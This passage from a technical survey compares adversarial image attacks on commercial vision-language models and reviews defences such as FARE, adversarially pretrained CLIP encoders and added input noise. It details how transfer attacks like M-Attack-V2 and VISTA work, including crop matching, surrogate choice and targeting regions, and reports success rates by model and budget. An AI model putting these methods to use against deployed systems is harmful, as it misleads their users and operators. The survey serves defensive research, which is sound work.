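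The generator worked differently with T5 as the text encoder. T5 mixes information between words before the generator receives any vectors, so the vector for the second shape also contains the relation. Hiding the relation word from the generator had little effect, but hiding the second shape word halved accuracy on both shapes and relations. Wang and colleagues could also move the objects by editing only that word's vector. When they subtracted the average direction for "lower left" and added three times the direction for "lower right", the objects changed places accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

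A single vector held both the object and the relation, so small changes in wording disrupted the relation. The table shows the effect of adding "the" or removing "is".

| Form of the prompt | Random vectors: shapes | Random vectors: relation | T5: shapes | T5: relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square is above blue circle | 88% | 84% | 86% | 81% |
| red square is above the blue circle | 90% | 86% | 92% | 50% |
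| red square above the blue circle | 88% | 84% | 94% | 40% |
| the red square is above the blue circle | 90% | 83% | 92% | 53% |

With T5, adding "the" before the second object lowered accuracy on relations by 31 points, although the generator drew the right shapes slightly more often. The errors were also skewed in one direction. Across a balanced set of prompts, the first object was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second in images 128 pixels wide. The extra word shifted the vector in a way that changed where the generator placed the objects.

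This matters for adversarial suffixes because it shows how harmless extra words can destroy a relation but leave both objects intact. The effect is probably smaller in large generators, whose training prompts vary much more than those in this experiment. Wang and colleagues found a few similar heads in PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator that uses T5, but the model drew objects and relations with more than trivial accuracy for only 8 of 30 object pairs, which leaves little correct behaviour to study.

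### Reasoning in words

Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning, lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average across 17 models and 13 spatial datasets. The method improves performance on many mathematical problems, so it might have been expected to help a language model that uses the layout poorly.

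For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average fell from 62.7 to 59.7 per cent. Accuracy dropped from 83.8 to 76.1 per cent on one set of questions about depth and distance but rose from 55.4 to 57.1 per cent on another three-dimensional benchmark. The researchers also tested eight models that other groups had built by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason step by step. Seven scored below the original model, two of them by less than a point.

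A control experiment without usable images suggests why. Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image with plain grey and added the correct answer, "cannot determine from the image", as an option. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76 per cent of the time when it answered directly but only 43 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. Two of the specially trained models chose it less than 8 per cent of the time. Asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, one described the cave at the bottom of the grey image and gave coordinates.

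The picture contains no caves or trees, so such answers come from general knowledge about them. The longer a model writes, the more it may rely on this knowledge. The control shows that this happens when the picture is blank, but it does not prove that the same mechanism causes the errors on real pictures.

The GPT models, the only commercial models that Kancheti and colleagues tested, do not show the same clear loss. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered GPT-5's by 0.65, and the largest change among the five GPT models was a drop of 1.2 points. The researchers suggest that shorter reasoning helps, since GPT-5 mini wrote about 350 characters of reasoning per question and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking about 3,600. Cui and colleagues also got mixed results, with an increase for Qwen2-VL-2B and a decrease for Gemma 3. The broad claim in the title of Kancheti and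 colleagues' study therefore fits several open models better than it fits the GPT models.

### An inference about steering

These findings may explain why attacks on spatial relations are weak against image-to-text models, though none of the studies above tests this. An attack that matches vectors can steer only what those vectors encode. If a bird to the left of a vase and a bird to the right of it have nearly the same vector, the attack has almost nothing to change.

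Suppose two pictures with different objects have a similarity of 0.70, and two pictures with the same objects in opposite positions have a similarity of 0.98. An attack on the object can raise similarity to its target by up to 0.30, but an attack on the relation can raise it by only 0.02. Differences in lighting or background could account for much of that 0.02, so the optimiser could close the gap without changing the relation.

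Weak coding of relations would explain both the low benign accuracy on spatial questions and the low success rates, 15 to 29 per cent, that Xu and colleagues measured on their surrogates. They used AttackVLM, which compares pictures through summary vectors. The objective that Kwak and colleagues use would have the same weakness for relations, perhaps to a greater degree, because it matches crops of the picture to the vector of a whole caption, and a crop contains no information about its position in the picture.

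The main problem for this explanation is that Cui and colleagues could read positions from the patch vectors almost perfectly, and changing those vectors changed the answer. The explanation can therefore hold only for attacks on a summary vector, or for models with weaker encoders than Qwen's. Another possible explanation is that the language model gives the same relation whatever the question asks, as in many of the errors described above. In that case, even a perfect change to the encoder's vectors might not produce the target answer.

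The high success rates of adversarial suffixes on spatial prompts, 67 to 91 per cent, also seem to contradict the inference, because an attacker should have little control over a relation that the text encoder barely stores. But destroying a relation requires much less control than choosing a new one, and the effect of adding "the" shows how easily a generator can lose a relation without an attack. If the inference is right, suffixes should often remove the requested relation but produce the attacker's relation no more often than random suffixes do. If optimised suffixes produced the attacker's relation clearly more often, the inference would be wrong for image generators.

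For image-to-text models, an experiment could use photographs whose left-right relation the model reports correctly in both the original and the mirrored version. One attack would perturb the original to match the mirrored version's summary vector, and another would perturb it to match all the mirrored version's patch vectors, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. Random noise of the same size would show how often answers change by chance, and an attack on the object instead of the relation would confirm that the optimisation works.

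| Summary-vector attack | Patch-vector attack | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The summary vector barely encodes the relation, as the inference predicts |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The summary vector encodes the relation well enough to steer it, so the inference is wrong |
| Fails | Fails, though the patch vectors come close to the target | The language model depends on small differences that remain between the vectors |
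| Fails | Fails, and the patch vectors stay far from the target | The budget or the optimisation is too weak to test the inference |

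## Attacks on commercial models across generations

Commercial models and the attacks on them both improve, so an attack's success rate alone cannot show whether a newer model is more robust. A fair test would use the same attack, budget, pictures and judge on models of different ages. Few published results meet that standard, but some come close enough to allow a comparison between generations. All of the attacks below compute their changes on open surrogate models.

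### Why older attacks rarely transferred

AttackVLM, which matches whole pictures using a single surrogate model, hardly works on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues found in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) that it succeeded on at most 2 per cent of pictures against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

To find out why, they examined failures from AttackVLM and two other attacks. The changes were spread almost evenly across the picture and contained few recognisable details of the target. Some of the models' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", so the attack had disrupted the description without moving it towards the target. The share of vague answers ranged from 6 per cent for AttackVLM on GPT-4o to 76 per cent for AnyAttack on Gemini 2.0.

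Li and colleagues built an attack, M-Attack, on two ideas. The first is to match parts of the picture instead of the whole. In each round, the program takes a random crop of the altered picture, enlarges it and adjusts the alterations to bring the crop's vector closer to that of the target picture or a crop from it. Because the crop changes each round, the alterations have to work at many positions and sizes, and details of the target gradually build up.

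Matching whole pictures produced the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models. A very close match on a surrogate can therefore indicate overfitting. AttackVLM raises the same suspicion about matching pictures to captions.

Second, M-Attack uses three surrogates at once, raising the average similarity across CLIP models that divide the picture into patches of different sizes. A change that exploits a peculiarity of one model adds little to this average. Using a single surrogate instead lowered success by about 40 per cent.

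### M-Attack in 2025

The main test used 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 rounds. The model under attack described both the altered picture and the target picture, and an automatic judge scored how similar the descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as a successful attack.

Li and colleagues also gave each target picture several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and had GPT-4o check which keywords the description matched.

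| M-Attack, budget 16/255 | Success rate | At least one keyword | More than half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

AnyAttack, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, reached 42 per cent on GPT-4o, 48 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and 23 per cent on Claude 3.5. M-Attack more than doubled the rate on GPT-4o but raised it by only six percentage points on Claude 3.5.

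### M-Attack-V2

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce a drawback of random crops. (The first author, Xiaohan Zhao, is not the Zhao who led the work on AttackVLM.) The gradients from successive crops had a cosine similarity of almost zero, so each round pushed the pixels in a direction nearly unrelated to the last. This happened even when the crops overlapped heavily, because moving the crop by only a few pixels changes the contents of every patch that the vision encoder processes.

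M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops before it changes the picture. Zhao and colleagues give an upper limit for the variance, or noise, of this average:

Var ≤ σ² / K + ((K − 1) / K) · ρ̄ · σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient from one crop, K is the number of crops and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their gradients. With ten uncorrelated crops, the variance falls to at most 10 per cent of its original value. If the correlation is 0.2, this upper bound is 28 per cent, and adding more crops cannot bring it below 20 per cent. In practice, averaging raised the similarity between successive gradients from about zero to about 0.2.

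The new version also adds a few pictures that resemble the target. These pull the altered picture towards what they all show, such as a child eating cake, and less towards details specific to one photograph.

These changes, together with a different set of surrogates and a different update rule, raised the success rate on Claude 3.7 from 37 to 67 per cent. When Zhao and colleagues removed both the averaging and the extra target pictures, the rate was still 62 per cent, so most of the gain on that model must have come from the surrogates or the update rule.

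Another of their experiments shows how much the surrogates matter. They ran the attack with pairs of CLIP models that differ in patch size.

| Success rate by surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

Claude 3.7 looks almost immune to attack with the first pair, but with the third it looks easier to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

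### GPT-6 and other 2026 models

The paper's original version, from February 2026, reports success rates of 100 per cent on GPT-5, 97 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30 per cent on Claude 4.0. A later revision adds newer models. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60 per cent of pictures with GPT-6 Astra and 61 per cent with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with at most 45 per cent for earlier attacks that use similar surrogates. M-Attack-V2 also reached 97 per cent on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 98 per cent on Grok 4.7 and 95 per cent on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

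The choice of surrogates also affects results on the GPT-6 models. MPCAttack, which adds two non-CLIP models to its CLIP surrogates, reached 48 per cent on GPT-6 Astra and 38 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol. When Zhao and colleagues added the same two models to their own set, their rates rose to 73 per cent on Astra and 75 per cent on Sol.

These figures are imprecise. With 100 pictures, a success rate near 60 per cent has a sampling error of about ten points in either direction. Results also vary between runs. M-Attack-V2's success rate against GPT-6 Luna, a third model in the family, is 76 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 58 per cent in another, at the same stated settings. For GPT-6 Astra, the results range from 60 to 69 per cent. The figures for several earlier attacks on Luna are identical in both tables, so the researchers apparently reran only their own attack.

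A larger test with 1,000 pairs of pictures gives better estimates of the attack's success rate: 53 per cent on GPT-6 Astra, 52 on GPT-6.1 Sol, 61 on GPT-6 Luna, 88 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97 on Grok 4.7. No earlier attack in that test had a success rate above 36 per cent on a GPT-6 model.

The budget also affects how the models compare.

| M-Attack-V2 success rate | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
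| GPT-4o | 58% | 93% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 2% | 22% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 13–20% | 44–51% | 58–68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

At 16/255, the largest budget tested, almost every attack attempt succeeds on both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the results can't show a difference in robustness between them. At 4/255, the attack success rate on the newer model is about half that on the older one, though part of this difference may reflect a change of judge.

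People can also sometimes see the changes made at the largest budget, 16/255. Zhao and colleagues showed people a mixture of altered and original pictures and asked them to find the altered ones. At 16/255, people identified 42 per cent of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the originals. At 8/255, they identified 27 per cent and wrongly flagged 7 per cent.

In successful attacks, the pixel changes often contained a recognisable rough shape of the target, such as a tree or an animal. Some of the models' errors may therefore describe a faint second image that an attentive person could also see. The correct answer is still the original scene, but this failure differs from responding to a pattern that means nothing to people.

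### Two attacks from autumn 2026

Most earlier attacks compare pictures using only the surrogate's final layer. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how different layers represent the same 1,000 pictures and captions. Several layers before the final one matched pictures with captions about as well as it did, and some resembled the layers of other models more closely than it did.

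Their method, O-Attack, uses this whole group of late layers. It also favours changes that work evenly across surrogates and versions of the picture. For example, one change might produce similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on three surrogates, and another might produce 0.5 on each. Both average 0.5, but O-Attack favours the second because it depends less on a single surrogate.

O-Attack succeeded in 77.1 per cent of attempts on average across ten commercial models, compared with 36.2 per cent for M-Attack using the same surrogates. It beat the strongest earlier method by a smaller margin, 11.6 points.

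Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, instead study where in the picture to make the changes. Their method, VISTA, hides parts of the picture and has an image-to-text model describe the rest. It then concentrates the changes on the regions that affected the descriptions most. The descriptions can come from the open model Qwen3-VL, so that the attacker never queries the target, or from the target itself, which takes 121 queries per picture.

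| Success rate, budget 16/255 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA without target queries | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA with target queries | 97% | 85% | 70% |

FOA-Attack extends M-Attack by also matching the vectors of individual patches. VISTA has no clear advantage over either method on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it has a very large advantage on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of that advantage comes from the hidden-region test. Without the test, the version of VISTA with target queries fell from 70 to 19 per cent on Claude, but only from 97 to 91 per cent on GPT-5.

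An attack can have a high success rate without closely matching the target. On GPT-5, the version of VISTA without target queries produced at least two of the three target keywords for 35 per cent of pictures, while M-Attack did so for 63 per cent.

### Comparing generations

The table below lists the main results by model family. Only figures in the same row share an attack, budget, set of images and judge, though M-Attack's settings differ slightly for some Claude models.

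| Attack and judge | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, judged by GPT-4o | GPT-4o: 95%<br>GPT-4.5: 95%<br>GPT-5: 98% | 3.5: 29%<br>3.7: 37%<br>4.0: 8% | 2.0 Flash: 78%<br>2.5 Pro: 83% |
| M-Attack-V2, judged by GPT-4o | GPT-4o: 99%<br>GPT-5: 100% | 3.7: 67%<br>4.0: 30% | 2.5 Pro: 97% |
| M-Attack-V2, judged by GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra: 60%<br>GPT-6.1 Sol: 61%<br>GPT-6 Luna: 76% | Sonnet 5.5: 97% | 3.8 Flash: 95% |
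| VISTA without target queries | GPT-5: 93% | Sonnet 4.6: 64% | 3.5 Flash: 81% |
| O-Attack | GPT-5.4: 77% | 4.6: 82% | 3.1: 81% |

Only the first two rows compare several generations under the same conditions, and they show no general improvement. GPT-5 was as easy to attack as GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was no harder to attack than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 4.0, however, resisted both attacks much better than Claude 3.7.

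The second and third rows use the same attack and budget but different judges. From the second row to the third, the rate falls from 100 to about 60 per cent for the two larger GPT models, rises from 30 to 97 per cent for Claude and hardly changes for Gemini. A difference in the judges' strictness is unlikely to explain both the fall and the rise, because a stricter or more lenient judge would tend to move all three families in the same direction.

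AttackVLM almost never works on any of these models, so its match rates provide a rough check on the judges. Descriptions of its images matched at least one target keyword about 8 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 13 to 15 per cent on Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, regardless of budget. Chance matches therefore seem to have become somewhat more common, perhaps because newer models write longer descriptions. This makes a stricter judge unlikely to explain the lower rates on GPT-6.

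The original M-Attack's success rate fell in the same way for GPT, from 98 per cent of pictures with GPT-5 to 40 per cent with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The GPT-6 models resist these particular attacks better than GPT-5, which fits the claim that newer models are more robust. That claim does not fit Claude between 4.0 and Sonnet 5.5.

It is less clear that the GPT-6 models are themselves robust. Their vision encoders may have less in common with CLIP, and the gain from adding other kinds of surrogate supports this explanation. OpenAI could also have changed how its systems process images before passing them to the model.

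Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of processing the altered pictures before giving them to older models. JPEG compression left M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-4o almost unchanged, at 97 per cent. Partly redrawing the pictures with a diffusion model reduced it to 72 per cent at a mild setting and 7 per cent at a strong one. The strong setting nearly generates a new picture, so it might also remove details that users need. Processing like this would lower success rates without making the model itself more robust.

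The last two rows cannot be compared with the others, because the same attack can have very different success rates in different studies. M-Attack succeeded against the open model LLaVA-1.5 on 95 per cent of pictures in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but on only 69 per cent in tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, who used different target pictures. Success also depends on the source pictures. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against Claude 3.7 on 67 per cent of ordinary photographs, 73 per cent of aerial images and 83 per cent of chest X-rays.

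### Reasoning models

If writing out its reasoning before answering helped a model notice a discrepancy between the original scene and the added details, attacks should succeed less often when it reasons more. This can be tested directly on GPT-5, because users can set its reasoning effort.

| Success rate by reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 98% | 96% | 93% |
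| FOA-Attack | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

M-Attack's rate falls by five points, which could be due to chance in a sample of only 100 pictures, and the other two attacks show no steady decline. Results for other models are similar. Li and colleagues found a success rate of 94 per cent on the reasoning model o1 and 95 per cent on GPT-4o. Reasoning changed the rate from 37 to 35 per cent for Claude 3.7 and from 78 to 81 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

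Without querying the target model, VISTA succeeded on 64 per cent of pictures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60 per cent with its extended thinking mode. Nie and colleagues report that more reasoning effort does not reliably defend against the attack and can make it more effective.

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning has little effect because it happens only in text, and the reasoning and ordinary versions of a model probably have similar vision components.

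OpenAI's o3 can reason in text and also enlarge part of a picture to examine it again. In some of Zhao and colleagues' tests, o3 called the centre of the picture unclear and zoomed in, but its final description still resembled the target. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98 per cent of pictures with o3, almost the same rate as with GPT-4o.

Zooming may not have helped because M-Attack-V2 optimises its changes on random crops, so an enlarged section is likely to contain details of the target too. Comparing the picture with a redrawn version might work better, since redrawing removed most of the attack's effect, but none of these experiments had a model make that comparison.

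### What the success rates measure

These attacks have a clearer baseline than Xu and colleagues' spatial tests. A model is very unlikely to describe an unaltered photograph as an unrelated target scene, and AttackVLM succeeds only 0 to 5 per cent of the time on commercial models, so the judges must rarely accept such a match by accident. Ordinary errors can therefore explain only a small part of a success rate of 60 or 97 per cent.

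However, an attack also counts as failed when the model's description fits neither the original picture nor the target, so GPT-6 Astra may have described fewer than 40 per cent of the altered pictures correctly. Measuring its robust accuracy would require comparing each answer with the original picture.

The judging also takes little account of detail. For the test with 1,000 pairs, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write most of the keywords, asking it for everyday words for the main subject, the action and a prominent setting. These categories cover objects well but give little weight to colours and none specifically to positions. GPT-5's descriptions matched every keyword for only 30 per cent of pictures, even though M-Attack-V2's success rate on that model was 100 per cent.

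Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked 300 samples and found that human judgements matched the similarity judge's decisions 93.7 per cent of the time. But this agreement concerns the overall scene. If the target shows a black dog to the left of a red car and the model describes a brown dog to the right of a blue car, the two descriptions could easily be similar enough to pass, although the colours and the relation are wrong.

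The results are therefore strong evidence that an attacker can change which objects and scenes a commercial model reports, but they provide little evidence on whether the attacker can change a single colour or spatial relation.

These four studies test attacks only on image-to-text models, so they do not show whether newer commercial image generators are more robust. A comparable test would send the same optimised and control prompts to several versions of a generator and record whether the service rewrites the prompts before generating images.

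## Training experiments: what makes a model more robust

Comparisons between commercial models can't show why a newer one is harder to attack, because developers change the size, training data, encoder and image processing together. Training experiments on open models change fewer things at once.

*Robustness in Both Domains* tests whether size alone makes a model more robust. It covers three CLIP models, from the smallest (L) to the largest (g), before and after training against attacks on their vision encoders. The attack had a perturbation budget of 2/255.

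| ImageNet accuracy | Ordinary CLIP, no attack | Ordinary CLIP, attacked | Robust version, no attack | Robust version, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 47.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 76.8% | 48.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 41.8% |

The larger encoders have slightly higher benign accuracy, but without special training they are no more robust, since all three score zero under attack.

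### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, write the goal as a min-max problem, which for a set of pictures is:

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here f is the model, θ its weights, x a picture, y the correct answer, δ the change to the pixels and L the loss. Each training step has two parts:

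1. Hold the weights fixed and run a few rounds of PGD to find the change that raises the loss most.
2. Hold that change fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture.

The program needs a new attack at every step, because changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. According to Wang and colleagues, this often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. (The first author, Zeyu Wang, did not work on the diffusion-transformer experiments described earlier.)

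Suppose one set of weights gives a loss of 0.1 on a picture and 4.0 on its worst altered version, while another gives 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select the first set and adversarial training would select the second, even though the second has a higher loss on the unaltered picture. This is the usual trade-off between benign and robust accuracy.

### Replacing the vision encoder

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use CLIP's frozen vision encoder, so a developer can replace it with a robust version. TeCoA, an early method, trained CLIP to match attacked ImageNet photographs to captions naming their classes. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this harms image-to-text models. The training uses only ImageNet's class names, so it can distort the vectors of everything else. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, although the rest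 of the model depends on that length.

Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or captions. For each picture, it minimises

max over δ of ‖v(x + δ) − v₀(x)‖²

where v₀ is the original encoder and v is the copy in training. The attack tries to move the altered picture's vector away from the original one, and the training pulls it back. Since δ = 0 is among the permitted changes, a small loss also guarantees that the new encoder gives nearly the old vector for the unaltered picture. The connector and language model can therefore stay as they are. FARE needs two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2 per cent of the computation that went into CLIP.

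| Vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | COCO captions (CIDEr), no attack | COCO captions, 4/255 | VQAv2 questions, no attack | VQAv2 questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

The stronger version of FARE lowers accuracy on unaltered questions by about 6 points and raises accuracy under attack by 30, though the attack still cuts accuracy by more than half. It protects better against targeted attacks. Using perturbations of up to 4/255 and 10,000 steps, Schlarmann and colleagues made the original LLaVA output a chosen sentence in all 150 attempts, but in none of the attempts on the version with this encoder.

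Transfer attacks make the FARE encoder look much more robust than direct attacks do. Pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP lowered ordinary LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. LLaVA with the FARE encoder scored 108.8 on the same pictures, so the attack had no visible effect, but an attack using FARE's own gradients lowered the score to 40.9. The lower transfer rates on the GPT-6 models could hide a similar weakness.

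Several later methods keep FARE's basic idea. Sim-CLIP, also from 2024, trains CLIP's encoder against attacks while holding its vectors close to the originals. *LORE* (2025) makes that closeness an explicit constraint and reports higher accuracy than FARE on both clean and attacked images. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that training an ordinary model at the full budget from the start transfers poorly to new tasks, and that raising the budget gradually avoids this.

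### Adversarial pretraining

Wang and colleagues suspected that brief training on ImageNet makes a model overfit to it, so they trained a CLIP vision encoder against attacks from the beginning, on billions of captioned web pictures. Under attacks of strength 4/255 on ImageNet, their encoder, ΔCLIP, classified 60.0 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 42.5 per cent for TeCoA and 35.4 per cent for FARE. A LLaVA model built on ΔCLIP scored 74.8 per cent on VQAv2 without an attack and 59.6 per cent under attacks of strength 4/255.

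That benign score is slightly higher than the 71.5 per cent for LLaVA with the original CLIP in the same test. But ΔCLIP is also larger, takes higher-resolution images and was trained on newer captions, so the result doesn't show that a model can become more robust without losing accuracy. A fair comparison would use an identical encoder trained without attacks, but the results don't include one. The gains are also uneven. On satellite images, ΔCLIP scored 37.8 per cent without an attack and 5.0 per cent with one, while a standard CLIP model at the same resolution scored 61.4 per cent without an attack.

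### Which robust encoders suit a language model

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared robust encoders trained in very different ways. Building an image-to-text model around each encoder takes a lot of resources, so they first devised a less demanding test to identify which encoders were worth using.

The test freezes the robust encoder r and trains only a matrix W that converts its vectors into CLIP's. W minimises the average of

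1 − cos(c(x), W · r(x))

where c is CLIP's vision encoder. The researchers then compared the converted vectors with CLIP's caption vectors to classify pictures from several datasets, under attack at 1/255. If a simple conversion is enough for this to work, the encoder already organises pictures much as CLIP does, and a language model should be able to use it.

Two large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well. Their developers used adversarial training, first on captioned web images and then on ImageNet labels. Four encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did much worse.

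Malik and colleagues next trained LLaVA's connector and language model on top of several of these encoders, which they kept frozen. They compared the results with FARE and Sim-CLIP, which they describe as plug-and-play defences. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions, under a strong combination of attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| Vision encoder (its adversarial training) | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
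|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP (none) | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE (ImageNet pictures, no labels) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP (ImageNet pictures) | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet labels) | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G (web captions, then ImageNet labels) | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (web captions) | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

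The study's headline result is that AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE under attack by 28 CIDEr points on captions and 11.7 percentage points on questions. On questions, about 3 of those points come from higher accuracy without an attack and about 8 from a smaller drop under attack, so robustness itself improved. By contrast, training on SpaceDG's spatial questions raised accuracy but left the drop from damaged pictures unchanged.

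Training the language model around the encoder cannot by itself explain the gains, because ViT-B/16 also had a language model trained around it and did worse than FARE under attack. The encoder's own training evidently matters a great deal.

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale multimodal adversarial pretraining is the critical factor, and that unimodal scale is not enough. Their comparison supports only part of this, because their purely visual encoders all learned from ImageNet, which is much smaller than the web datasets. Either scale or the use of captions could explain the gap. Better evidence for captions comes from AdvXLCLIP-L, which was never fine-tuned on ImageNet labels but beat both larger AdvXL models that were. Separating the two causes would require an encoder adversarially trained on equally many web images without captions.

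### Training the whole model against attacks

Adversarial training can also include the connector and language model. When Malik and colleagues tried this on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, the average caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under attack stayed near zero. Wang and colleagues had a similar failure and described the model as completely crashed.

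The same training, starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, raised accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent and the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5. It worked best with the vision encoder frozen. Updating the encoder too lowered the attacked caption score to 35.1, presumably because the shorter training damaged what the encoder had learned from web pictures.

All of these figures depend on how strong the test attack is. At 8/255, FARE scored 48.6 on COCO captions against a single attack that used one correct caption per picture, but only 17.9 against the combined attack, which uses several captions and is repeated on pictures that withstood earlier attempts. Results for targeted attacks differ even more. At the same budget, Wang and colleagues made LLaVA with FARE produce the chosen sentence in only 1 of 60 attempts with 5,000 steps, whereas Malik and colleagues report that most attempts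 succeeded with 10,000. They also used different target sentences and a higher-resolution version of FARE, so the extra steps may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Robust scores without robust training

Malik and colleagues also left LLaVA and its CLIP encoder unchanged and added random noise to each picture before the model processed it. This raised scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable to the robust models' and only slightly lowered scores on unaltered pictures.

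An attacked picture's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to the original's, and adding noise raised this to 0.71. The optimised change depends on precise pixel values, so noise disturbs that change more than it disturbs the scene. With AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial training of the whole model, the similarity was about 0.95 without noise, and adding noise hardly changed it.

The noise still helped when the attacker knew about it and optimised over many noisy copies. The researchers say the gains do not extend to attackers with full access who adapt to the defence. Changing the written prompt, for example by warning the model that the picture may have been altered, protected an ordinary LLaVA only marginally.

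### The cost in benign accuracy

In Malik and colleagues' comparison, replacing CLIP with FARE lowers the score on unaltered questions by 6 points, while replacing it with AdvXLCLIP-L lowers it by less than 3. Adversarial training of the whole model lowers that score by another 2.5 points but raises the score under attack by 4.3. Web-scale pretraining has made the trade-off between robustness and performance on unaltered inputs much milder, but it requires far more computation.

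The trade-off also depends on the task. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used CLIP models to measure how similar pictures look, and found that robust versions were 3 to 7 per cent more accurate than the originals even without an attack. Ignoring faint pixel patterns probably helps a model judge similarity, because people ignore them too.

### Robust text encoders

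Image generators need a different defence, because attacked prompts enter through the text encoder. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained both of CLIP's encoders to match attacked pictures to ordinary captions and attacked captions to ordinary pictures. The text attack mostly replaced the class name with an alternative from a language model. In these tests, each method was tested on the dataset it had been trained on.

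| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, text attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 88.6% | 79.7% | 59.2% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97.0% | 96.2% | 64.6% | 17.6% |
| TeCoA (attacked pictures only) | 95.9% | 92.0% | 63.3% | 15.8% |
| Attacked pictures and captions | 96.2% | 96.2% | 67.8% | 41.3% |

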